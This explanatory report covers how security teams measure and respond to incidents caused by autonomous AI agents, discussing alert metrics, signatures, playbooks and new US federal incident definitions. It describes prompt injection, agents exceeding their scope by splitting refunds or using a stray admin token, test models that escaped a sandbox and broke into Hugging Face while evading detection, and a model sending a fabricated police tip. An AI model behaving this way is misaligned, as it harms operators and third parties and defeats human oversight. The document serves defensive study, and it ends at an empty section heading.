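# Measuring Security and Responding to Incidents When AI Agents Act on Their Own

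## How security teams measure and respond, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools such as databases, email accounts and payment systems. Companies now give agents their own credentials and let them change real systems without a person approving each step. When an agent does harm, because an attacker misled it or it went beyond its task, somebody has to notice, stop it, work out what happened and repair the damage. Organisations already have security teams that do this for ordinary computer attacks, which is called incident response. These teams developed their methods to deal with human intruders and malware.

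### Alerts, signatures and playbooks

In a larger organisation these people work in a security operations centre, or SOC. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US not-for-profit company MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The SOC works from log data, the records left by events such as logins, software updates and transactions. There are far more records than people can read, so software filters them and raises an alert when an event, or a combination of events, looks suspicious.

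Much of that filtering works by comparing new activity with signatures, which are stored patterns of known malicious activity. The simplest signature is a fingerprint computed from a known malicious file. Antivirus software computes the same kind of fingerprint for each new file and blocks any that match. A slightly altered copy has a different fingerprint and gets through until someone adds that fingerprint too. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2012, warned that signature-based products need constant updating and often raise false positives, which are alerts with no malicious activity behind them. An organisation might receive thousands or even millions of intrusion alerts a day.

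The alternative is to record what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. In 2012 NIST considered most such profiling too inaccurate to use alone, but opinion has since shifted. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review of break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, advises defenders to rely less on static indicators, because attackers now change their infrastructure quickly and write custom malware that exists only in memory.

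An analyst who receives an alert checks the records behind it and searches for related ones, usually in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from many machines. The analyst then dismisses the alert or declares an incident. Each incident gets a category and a priority, and for common categories the team has a playbook, a written sequence of response steps. A playbook for a stolen password might tell the team to disable the account, end its open sessions, list everything it opened since the first suspicious login, tell the owners of that data, and issue new credentials. Software can carry out some of these steps automatically. Nobody can write a playbook for every situation, and *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, suggests documenting the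 most common incident types and a few procedures that would be urgent in an emergency.

### How teams time their work

Two averages dominate. For each incident *i*, let *s* be the moment it starts, *d* the moment the team detects it, and *c* the moment the team has contained and repaired it. Over *n* incidents, mean time to detect (MTTD) and mean time to respond (MTTR) are:

MTTD = (1/n) × Σ (dᵢ − sᵢ)

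MTTR = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − dᵢ)

These definitions come from the security vendor Cyberhaven and are common but not universal. WatchGuard, another vendor, stops the detection clock only when the team opens a case. Contrast Security's *Metrics That Actually Matter* starts the clock at the alert and stops it when an analyst acknowledges that alert. Suppose an attack begins on Monday at 09:00, the first alert fires on Thursday at 17:00, and an analyst acknowledges it ten minutes later. Detection took about 80 hours by Cyberhaven's definition but ten minutes by Contrast Security's, which would put the team in the best of that company's three performance levels. Readers therefore need to know where each clock starts before they compare two published MTTD figures.

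Dwell time is the period an attacker stays undetected in a network. For a single incident it equals *d* − *s*, but analysts tend to report the median across incidents because a few very long intrusions can raise the mean a lot. If a team finds nine intrusions after an hour each and a tenth after 122 days, the mean is about 12 days and the median is one hour. Kutscher puts the global median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11, and at 122 days for espionage cases. Dwell time leaves out intrusions nobody has found, and analysts often have to reconstruct the starting point from logs. Dwell times for one espionage backdoor came close to 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90, so the record of the first entry was gone long before anyone looked for it.

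Response time has a different weakness, which a small invented example makes plain. Two companies each have one incident in March. At both, an intruder starts using a stolen password at 10:00, the SOC detects the misuse at 10:30 and locks the account at 11:30. Both companies report an MTTD of 30 minutes and an MTTR of 60. At the first, the intruder is a person reading through a shared folder, one file every two minutes, and gets 45 files. At the second, the intruder runs a script that copies 20 customer records a second, and gets 108,000. If harm accrues at a steady rate, then

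damage = rate × (time to detect + time to respond)

and MTTR captures only the last term. Halving the response time would have saved the first company 15 files and the second 36,000 records. Time to contain, counted from the first harmful action to the last one that takes effect, at least covers both periods, though it too is silent on the rate.

Attacks have been getting faster even without AI agents. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which does the main damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that responds an hour after a break-in used to act before most hand-offs, but would now usually be too late.

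SOCs also count the alerts they handle, the tickets they close and the detection rules they write. NIST noted in 2012 that the number of incidents handled measures a team's workload and is a poor guide to its quality, since good prevention lowers the number. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports a stronger criticism from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that judging analysts by how many tickets they process or how fast they close them gives them a reason to dismiss alerts as false positives without investigating. AI agents make all of these measures even harder to rely on.

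### The response cycle and its 2025 revision

For more than a decade, the standard description of incident response was the four-phase cycle in NIST Special Publication 800-61. In the first phase, preparation, a team writes its plans, gathers its tools and sets up logging. In the second, detection and analysis, it works through alerts. The third phase combines containment, which stops the incident from spreading, eradication, which removes malware, disables hijacked accounts and fixes the weakness that let the attacker in, and recovery, which returns systems to normal operation, often from clean backups. In the fourth phase, the team reviews what happened and uses the lessons to improve its preparation.

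Revision 3, which NIST published in April 2025, replaced the circular model. Nelson and colleagues explain that the old model suited a time when incidents were relatively rare, narrow in scope and usually over in a day or two. A separate team could handle an incident and review it afterwards. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months, which is too long to wait for the lessons.

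The new model uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general catalogue of the results a security programme should achieve:

| Phase in the older cycle | Functions in Revision 3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, plus Improvement |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, plus Improvement |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement |

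Improvement is a category within Identify. It appears in three of the four rows because teams should now share lessons as soon as they learn them. Govern, Identify and Protect are part of the organisation's everyday risk management, and only Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. The revision also gives work to people outside the response team, including senior management, lawyers, press officers, the owners of affected systems and outside providers.

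Revision 3 gives responders less practical instruction than the 2012 guide, which explained how to analyse an alert and included a checklist for handling an incident. Nelson and colleagues dropped most of that material, reasoning that technical detail changes too fast for a fixed document. Revision 3 instead sets out what a team should achieve and leaves much of the how to other sources. It also lets organisations use whichever cycle suits them. The four phases remain in use. Robert Saul, who manages customer incident response at Amazon Web Services, called them proven in an abstract for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May, but added that each one needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent.

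### One request, from the model to the changed system

For example, an employee of an online shop might ask an agent to refund a customer who paid twice for one order.

1. The request goes to the harness, the software around the model. The harness adds the operator's standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer, and sends all of it to the model as text.
2. The model returns text as well. This may be a reply to the employee or a tool call, here a query for the customer's recent payments. Nothing outside has changed yet.
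3. The harness compares the tool call with its own rules on which tools the agent may use and within what limits. This is the first permission check. It is also the point at which the harness can pause and ask a person to approve. A query would normally go straight through, while a large refund might wait. The harness writes the call to its log.
4. The harness attaches a credential, such as an access token (a secret string that identifies the caller to another program), and sends the call over the network. A careful operator routes this traffic through a gateway that permits only listed destinations and keeps its own record.
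5. The payment system checks what that credential may do. This is the second permission check. If the credential is sufficient, the system carries out the call and writes an entry in its own audit log.
6. The result returns to the harness, which adds it to the trajectory, the ordered record of the run, and sends the updated text to the model. The model now produces a second tool call, for the refund itself. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and this time money moves.

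The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness stops it.

In this ordinary set-up, neither permission check compares the action with what the employee asked for. If the token allows refunds of up to $500 to any customer, the payment system will accept a $500 refund to the wrong customer. That refund is an out-of-scope action, meaning one that the credential allows but that falls outside the task and authority the operator gave the agent.

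A person's approval could catch it, but people can approve only so many actions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that the identity-security company BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents over four weeks, arising from about 132,000 requests. That is nearly ten commands per request. The figures cover one kind of agent and come from a vendor with a product to sell, but they give an idea of how many approvals a person would have to make if every step needed one.

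The logs differ in who writes them and who holds them. When a company rents an agent from a vendor, the vendor may hold the trajectory, while the company keeps the audit logs of the systems the agent touched. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, argues that investigators should rely on those audit logs and treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim that needs evidence. His firm has a commercial interest in the question, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent that can alter its own monitoring can corrupt the first log in the list above but has a much harder time reaching one that another system writes and stores.

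### Agents under attack and agents that exceed their task

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file. The agent's model receives that material as text alongside the operator's instructions, so the agent may carry out the planted instructions with the operator's credentials.

In the refund example, a customer's email might contain a hidden line telling the agent to send the money to another account. If the agent complies, the security team has an attacker, a motive and a planted text to find. But an agent can also exceed its task without anyone telling it to. If the email is innocent and the refund is over the agent's $500 limit, the agent might split it into three smaller refunds, or use an administrator's token it comes across in a configuration file.

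US agencies have built this distinction into policy. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The practices focus on "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. NIST's plans for SP 800-61 make a similar distinction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

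The second part would cover fairly new ground. All seven example incidents in Revision 3 involve an attacker. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, listed three roles for AI as a basis for new guidance: victim, deceiver and force-multiplier. Each involves an attack or a defence against one. The closest earlier category may be "improper usage", from 2012, in which an authorised user breaks the organisation's rules. Improper usage at least starts from valid credentials, as an agent's unprompted overreach often does.

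During an incident, it can be hard to tell whether an agent was misled by a prompt injection or overreached unprompted. A BeyondTrust expert, whose article Lebanon24 summarises, objects that the agent's intent is often unknown at that point, and that the investigator has an identity, its permissions and a list of actions to work from. The cause may not matter much for the first few minutes, since cutting off the agent's credentials makes sense either way. It matters soon afterwards, because the team can look for planted text and remove it only if there was a prompt injection. If the agent overreached unprompted, there is no intruder to shut out, and the agent may do the same thing when given the same task again.

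## Why alert counts, signatures and fixed playbooks mislead for AI agents

A security team that measures its performance by alert counts assumes that alerts rise and fall with harm. Signatures depend on harmful activity looking different from normal activity and recurring in the same form. A fixed playbook depends on a known cause and a step that reliably stops it. These assumptions hold often enough to be useful against human intruders and malware, but they fail more often with agents, each for different reasons.

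### What an alert count measures

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day and that 10 of those calls do harm. The company runs a detector that flags 99% of harmful calls (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). On an average day that gives:

true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

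About one alert in a thousand is real. At five minutes each, reviewing a single day's alerts would take about 830 hours, so the company would need more than 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

The detector is good by most standards. The trouble is the base rate, the share of all calls that are harmful, which here is 1 in 100,000. With base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

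precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% would add one true alert every ten days. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a thousandth of its current level. Security teams had this problem long before agents, but agents make it worse because they add a great deal of activity, and their harmful calls look much like their harmless ones, which makes a low false-alarm rate harder to reach.

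The result also depends on whether the team counts single calls or whole runs. Suppose the million calls belong to 10,000 runs of 100 calls each, and all 10 harmful calls fall in two of those runs. A detector that judges whole runs, with the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, raises about 100 false alerts and two true ones a day. Analysts can handle that many, but the alert count has dropped by 99% without any change in the agents' behavior. The alerts also come later, because the detector needs to see a good part of a run before it can judge it.

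False alerts make up nearly the whole total, so the total is a poor guide to harm. The same invented company might see its daily figures change in any of these ways:

| What changed | Alerts a day | Harmful calls flagged | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 10,010 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| The agents make half as many harmful calls | 10,005 | 4.95 | 0.05 |
| A better detector halves the false-alarm rate | 5,010 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
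| Analysts raise the alert threshold; sensitivity falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5% | 5,006 | 6 | 4 |
| Half of the agents move to a platform whose logs never reach the detector | 5,005 | 4.95 | 5.05 |

If the agents became twice as safe, the team would receive five fewer alerts out of 10,000 and would probably not notice. The last three rows look alike on a dashboard, but one is a real improvement, and in the other two the team misses four or five of the ten harmful calls.

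A security team can easily end up in the bottom row by accident. When an approved agent floods the queue with alerts, the quickest fix is to exempt its program from all the rules. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, advises against this. It recommends silencing specific noisy behaviours, such as repeated package installations on build machines, while keeping the alerts for credential access and unusual outbound traffic, even when an approved agent triggers them.

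A low alert count can mean that monitoring has missed an attack. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two organisations that asked the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to test them by attacking them. At the first, the testers took over several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved on to further systems, and the security operations centre (SOC) never flagged them. At the second, the SOC caught and isolated the first attempt. Comparing the two by number of alerts would have made the first organisation look safer, which was wrong. Harm done by an AI agent can also stay hidden. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days.

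In an opinion piece for the professional association ISACA, Ali Nouman argues that vulnerabilities closed, policies implemented and mean time to respond all assume a stable set of systems and threats driven by people, so dashboards can improve while exposure grows. He offers no data, and the arithmetic above holds without his point about people, since the same total would mislead a team whose intruders were all human. In either case, the team needs an independent check on how much it misses. To provide one, someone has to plant a known number of harmful actions, as CISA's testers did.

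### One command, two tasks

A signature matches a file, command or network address regardless of its purpose. That is usually enough for malware, because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a file that matches a malware signature. But an AI agent's harmful calls often use the same commands and valid credentials as its useful ones.

The online shop's agent, for example, might have permission to delete customer records. In the morning a customer asks the shop to erase her data, and the agent correctly deletes record 4417. In the afternoon an employee asks the agent to clean up duplicate entries, and it mistakes record 4418 for a duplicate and deletes that too. The database log now has two entries with the same account and the same command, and their record numbers differ by one digit. A rule that matches the command will flag both deletions or neither.

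A signature checks only the call, but whether the call is harmful also depends on the task. When the same call is right for one task and harmful for another, no signature can classify it correctly both times. A better rule would need the task as an input, which the database does not ordinarily receive. Signatures have the same problem with a dishonest employee who uses valid access, but a company has fewer dishonest employees than it has agents making thousands of calls a day.

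Even a real break-in can look legitimate. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from the company's research environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They got in by planting code in a dataset, and one of Hugging Face's own data-processing programs ran that code. Elastic points out that commands executed this way can appear in the logs as the work of a legitimate service account.

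Signatures also depend on the same behavior recurring. A model normally chooses each piece of its output partly by chance, so two runs that start from the same request can end in different tool calls. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives this nondeterminism and the capacity to act autonomously as the reason established security practice is not enough for agents. In the refund example, the agent might split a large refund into three in one run, use an administrator's token in the next, and ask for approval in the third. A signature written after the first run would catch only a repeat of it. Rerunning the task to see what went wrong may not help either. If an agent takes the harmful route once in 200 runs, there is a 61% chance that it will not take that route in any of 100 reruns.

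An agent can also change its methods when something blocks it. At Hugging Face, the agent kept moving its command-and-control channel, the connection an intruder uses to direct the machines it has broken into. It used ordinary public services for this, including text-sharing sites. Such a channel rarely leaves a stable address for defenders to match, and blocking the services outright would also block legitimate users.

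Hugging Face's responders did notice some recurring patterns: the agent retried actions that had already succeeded, followed a skilled exploit with a malformed command, and searched for strings related to the test it was taking. Elastic suggests using these signs to add context to other alerts, not as sufficient grounds for blocking anything. That seems right, because a harmless agent that has lost track of its earlier steps will also repeat itself. The signs are therefore much more useful for telling an agent from a person than for telling a harmful agent from a useful one.

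### Playbooks without an attacker to evict

Most of the stolen-password playbook described earlier also works on an agent that has exceeded its refund limit. Disabling the account stops the refunds, along with everything else the agent was doing, and the list of opened records is still useful. The last step, issuing new credentials, shuts out a thief who knew only the old password, but it doesn't stop the agent, which receives the new credentials and may be given the same task tomorrow.

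TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports that the Gartner analyst Craig Porter told a security conference, "There may be no attacker here." Porter expects internal breaches of company policy to cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, and malicious attacks to cause the rest. The figure is a forecast that covers employees who share too much information with an AI system as well as agents that go astray, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents overreach unprompted.

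A playbook's containment step can also fail because the agent finds another route. The agent at Hugging Face first tried to make the dataset service fetch information from an internal cloud address, but the request failed because the service had a list of permitted addresses. The agent then got the service to read files from its own disk, which exposed stored secrets and some of the program's source code, and afterwards planted the code described above. The first defence worked as Hugging Face had designed it, but the break-in still succeeded. Human intruders change route too, but an agent can try many variations with little effort. For this reason, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. A team that blocks one route and closes the ticket may be closing it too early. Revoking the agent's authority, which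 a later section discusses, works better than blocking routes one at a time.

Stopping an agent can itself do damage. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) draws on cases that Saul's team at Amazon Web Services has handled. It reports that customers improvise containment during incidents and sometimes do more damage than the attacker. Shutting down an agent can leave other systems with corrupted data. For example, if the shop's team stops its agent after the agent has sent a refund but before it has updated the accounts, the shop's books will not show the refund. Reverting to an earlier version of a model can break services that rely on the current one, and isolating the database a model retrieves documents from can take a live product offline. Saul gives no numbers for how often containment causes such damage.

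### What NIST's workshop found wanting

NIST raised these problems with practitioners at a workshop on May 14, 2026, which had more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, opened the workshop by asking whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether incidents involving AI differed from other incidents. NIST published the findings as Internal Report 8621 and announced them on November 2 in the notice *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

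The report describes problems throughout the response cycle, according to a summary by the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Monitoring of networks, machines and user accounts may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised agent actions. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many tools and connected services. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because similar conditions can lead to different outputs. A model provider, cloud company or reseller may hold the records they need, and participants wanted contracts that secure access to that evidence before an incident. MeriTalk quotes the report's conclusion that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

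The speakers differed over how much to rebuild. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the agent-security company Zenity rejects both the view that AI is ordinary IT and the view that responders should start afresh. He thinks the life cycle still applies but has a crack in each phase:

- In detection, the signals to watch for move into the model's reasoning.
- In containment, the team has to restrict what the agent may do, where it used to cut off part of a network.
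- In recovery, the team has to produce evidence for those who oversee the system as well as repaired software.
- In investigation, the team cannot reconstruct a run unless it was already capturing the necessary conditions beforehand.

Saul's abstract is more conservative. He describes responding to AI incidents as the same planning applied to new assets and new ways of failing, "not a new discipline". James Perry, who heads incident response at CrowdStrike, is closer to Lambros and argues that older methods do not suit infrastructure that is short-lived and often keeps no logs. All three work for companies that sell products or services in this area. Internal Report 8621 collects the views of the people who attended, so it is good evidence of where practitioners run into trouble but weak evidence of how often they do.

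The workshop participants' recommendation to collect "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what goes on inside the AI system before it acts, deserves some caution. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote the TechRadar article would instead monitor identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He objects that the October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA list the model, the harness, the host machine and the network as places to monitor but omit identity. The two proposals are compatible, since the workshop's participants also asked for closer control over the accounts and credentials that agents use. A company that rents its agent would probably start with the account logs it already has.

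NIST plans work in six connected areas. The largest is the update of SP 800-61, which includes a proposal to separate attacks on AI systems from unintended harm. NIST may also revise SP 800-92, its log management guide, to cover events in a model's life cycle and the evidence investigators need. It may revise SP 800-150, its guide to sharing threat information, as well. A new community of interest would run exercises and share lessons, and Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium would work on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. Participants also raised a conflict that better logging will make worse. Investigators want prompts, outputs and tool-use records kept, but those records may contain the sensitive information that the organisation has to protect.

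MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines. Some basic choices are also still open. Nelson, who co-wrote Revision 3, asked the workshop which example incidents should motivate new guidance, and pointed out that Revision 3 does not assume defenders use AI themselves. For now, the October practices are the closest thing to guidance on agents that overreach. The agencies tied many of those practices to items in the existing Cybersecurity Framework, which suggests that they too expect to extend the old practice rather than replace it.

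### Existing rules against an agent-driven intrusion

The strongest argument for current tools comes from the same Hugging Face break-in. Using public accounts of the attack, Elastic matched each stage to detection rules it already ships to customers. Most are general rules for servers and cloud accounts, though about ten are specific to AI, such as one that fires when an AI program reads sensitive files.

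| What the agent did | Existing rules that match |
|---|---|
| Ran code inside a data-processing program | A server program starts a command shell, or downloads and runs a file |
| Collected passwords and keys | A program reads credential files or searches widely for secrets |
| Used the stolen keys on internal and cloud systems | An account reads many secrets in quick succession, checks its own permissions from an unfamiliar program, or appears at a new address |
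| Communicated through public websites | A program contacts a file-sharing site, or an AI program contacts an unusual domain or encodes data just before sending it |

These rules describe outcomes. The agent could vary its commands and move its channel from site to site, but to make progress inside Hugging Face it still had to run code, obtain and use credentials, and communicate with the outside. A rule that detects one of those actions holds up much better when the agent changes its methods than a rule that matches a particular file or address.

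Elastic's mapping does not show how well the rules would have performed. Elastic wrote it after the event, from published reports, and used mock data to replay the intrusion. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and does not claim complete coverage, particularly of harnesses built to evade the rules. It also has a product to sell. The missing false-alarm rate matters most, because programs on a busy system constantly read credentials and contact new domains for legitimate reasons. Elastic says that a campaign like this increases alert volume, and recommends using a language model to group the alerts into chains. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion in a similar way, when AI-based triage connected signals that separate rules might have left unconnected.

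The mapping also covers only harm that takes the form of a break-in. Elastic's rules might well catch the agent that got around the $500 refund limit using an administrator's token from a configuration file, but they would not catch the one that split the refund into three. That agent made three permitted calls to the payment system. It started no shell, took no secret and contacted nobody unusual, so only a comparison with the task and the limit would show that anything was wrong.

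### Speed, authority and Knight Capital

Many writers on the subject focus on speed. Porter warns that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. In *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response*, Abid and Nanda (2025) discuss attackers who use AI. They say mean times to detect and recover are ill-suited to attacks that succeed within minutes or seconds.

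But better measures are not easy to design. One of the five that Abid and Nanda propose, the AI Amplification Ratio, divides the number of malicious actions carried out with AI by the total number of malicious actions. The second number includes the first, so the ratio can never exceed 1. Yet their rating scale runs past 2, and it labels everything up to 1 "Good", meaning that AI had little or no influence. An attack that an AI system carried out from start to finish would score 1 and get the best rating.

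Investigators at Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent took over roughly five days, or two to three a minute on average. Ordinary software has done far more damage in far less time. Although the actions came in bursts and many copies of the agent worked in parallel, a team that recognised the intrusion in its first hour could still have prevented most of it.

Knight Capital was a US stockbroking firm whose routing software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's October 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers in the summer of 2012 but missed the eighth, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using years before. The new code reused a flag that had once activated that function. When the market opened on August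 1, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated the old function, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already bought or sold enough. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Starting about 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the router and named the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. (In the OpenAI and Hugging Face case, an alert on June 27, 2026 also did not stop a run.) Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working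 correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

Almost everything that goes wrong with agents went wrong at Knight, even though its software was entirely deterministic. The router had full authority to trade, each order looked like any other, there was no attacker, and the improvised containment added to the damage. Speed and authority therefore explain a good part of the problem even without AI, and automatic limits are an old remedy for that part. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control over the firm's total exposure. An automatic limit works equally well on a faulty router and on an agent, and it doesn't depend on someone reading an email first.

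Knight's faulty function made the same error with every flagged order, so one correct diagnosis was enough to fix it for good. An agent may try another route when one is blocked, so a team can diagnose the first route correctly, block it, and face a different one an hour later.

### Which parts of the old practice survive

Outcome rules still work best, provided that a team measures their false alarms on its own systems. Practitioners also want to extend existing monitoring by recording what is normal for each agent. The training institute SANS lists request volume, call patterns, destinations and time of day, and adds that every agent should have an owner and a known set of data it may reach. Such a record should work well for an agent that issues refunds all day, but less well for a general assistant whose tasks change every hour, since almost anything can be normal for it. The company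 also has to know which agents it has, and SANS cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory.

Playbooks are still useful for incidents involving AI agents, but in a different form. In May 2026, CISA learned that keys to its cloud accounts were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the agency lost time at the start because it had no playbook for GitHub or cloud incidents and had to write one during the response. The incident did not involve an agent, but an agent would have been unlikely to make improvising easier. For AI systems, Saul recommends decision trees prepared in advance with the engineers and business owners. Each tree sets out what a system does for the business, the ways to contain it, the losses each would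 cause and who has the authority to accept them. NIST, NSA and CISA go further and recommend a written policy of responses to defined scenarios, with the infrastructure to enforce it automatically.

Such a plan can specify in advance that the first step is to cut off the agent's access. The later steps have to depend on what the team finds, and the plan needs to include a check that the behaviour has stopped before anyone closes the case.

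Signatures of known malicious files and addresses are still easy to run and worth running, since agents can download old malware. But a team cannot treat a lack of matches as evidence that its agents are behaving properly. Alert counts are still useful, in a limited way, as a measure of workload, which is how NIST used incident counts in 2012. A manager whose five analysts receive 10,000 alerts a day learns something important about staffing but almost nothing about how much harm the agents are doing.

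## Deciding what counts as an incident and how severe it is

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of runs. Like mean time to detect, it changes when a team changes what it counts as an incident. The definition rarely matters when someone uses a stolen password, because the thief wasn't allowed on the network in the first place. An agent usually is allowed there, so before the team can say that something went wrong, it needs a written statement of the agent's task.

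### Writing down an agent's scope

In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents instructions that identify the scope of the task and any restrictions or rules of engagement. For the online shop's refund agent, the written scope might fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Refund customers who paid twice for the same order |
| Permitted systems | Payment records (read), customer email (read), refund service (write) |
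| Permitted methods | One refund per duplicate payment, up to $500, to the card that paid; a person handles anything larger |
| Forbidden outcomes | Money sent to any other account; customer records changed or deleted; use of a credential not listed here |
| Owner | The payments manager, who can pause the agent and decides doubtful cases |
| Credentials | The agent's own refund token, valid for one day; a read-only database account |

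The entry on methods rules out splitting a large refund into three smaller ones, which the $500 limit alone would allow. The forbidden outcomes are there because no list of methods is complete. If the agent pays a stranger in a way nobody thought of, the team can still tell that the payment was out of scope.

The credentials entry takes the most work. A checklist by Saul includes execution roles, API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and the trust between services, which can let someone with access to one service reach another. CISA and its partners advise companies not to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. According to TechInformed, their guidance also recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, tied to authorised roles. If the refund agent used an employee's login, the logs would not show which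 of the two had acted. Even a separate credential does not show who influenced the agent. The guidance describes a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few privileges manipulates into doing what that person could not do directly.

A general assistant gets a new task with every request, so its task entry has to come from the request, while the other entries can stay fixed. The team should date each version of the entries and keep the old ones. If the team judges last month's actions by a rule written today, the incident rate can rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

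### The federal definition of a control incident

The October document contains ten voluntary practices. Its title refers to super intelligence, or SI, because a recent executive order requires US agencies to use that term for AI in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable an agent is. The document does not give legal or compliance guidance, but a law firm writing in National Law Review expects courts and companies to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct and to use the definitions in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

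The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as singling out agents that are not yet on the market and have "reduced safeguards". The practices "may also apply" to deployers, the companies that put finished agents to work. The practices are grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Later sections cover the agencies' recommendations on monitoring, shutdown, evidence, restart and notification.

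Under the agencies' definition, an event is an SI control incident if it meets all of these conditions:

- One or more agents acted, whether in development, in evaluation or in ordinary use.
- The action was significant.
- The action was uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.
- The action compromised a policy, control or security measure that the operator had set to limit the task or to keep people in control.

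An event can count as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. The operator's limits can be explicit or implicit, which is sensible because nobody can write down everything an agent should not do. But reviewers can easily disagree about implicit limits and about what is "significant". A written scope settles many of these disagreements in advance.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

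### An agent as the source or the target of harm

US law defines a cybersecurity incident roughly as an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. An imminent threat of either also counts. NIST, NSA and CISA compare this definition with that of a control incident, and explain that a control incident is caused by an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident is something that happens to a system or its information.

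Official work on AI incidents has mostly treated the AI system as the target. According to SecurityWeek, a CISA exercise with more than 50 AI experts covered incidents that endanger an AI system, other systems that depend on it, or the information they hold, and that disrupt the AI system's behaviour enough to require intervention. An agent that deletes customer records while running smoothly fits that description poorly. Nelson also links the role of AI as victim or target to a working definition shared by NIST and a CISA playbook.

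One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the agents were the source and Hugging Face's systems were the target. OpenAI would record a control incident and Hugging Face a cybersecurity incident, so adding the two companies' totals would count the break-in twice. A control incident can also happen without a break-in. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical equipment without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

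### Four cases

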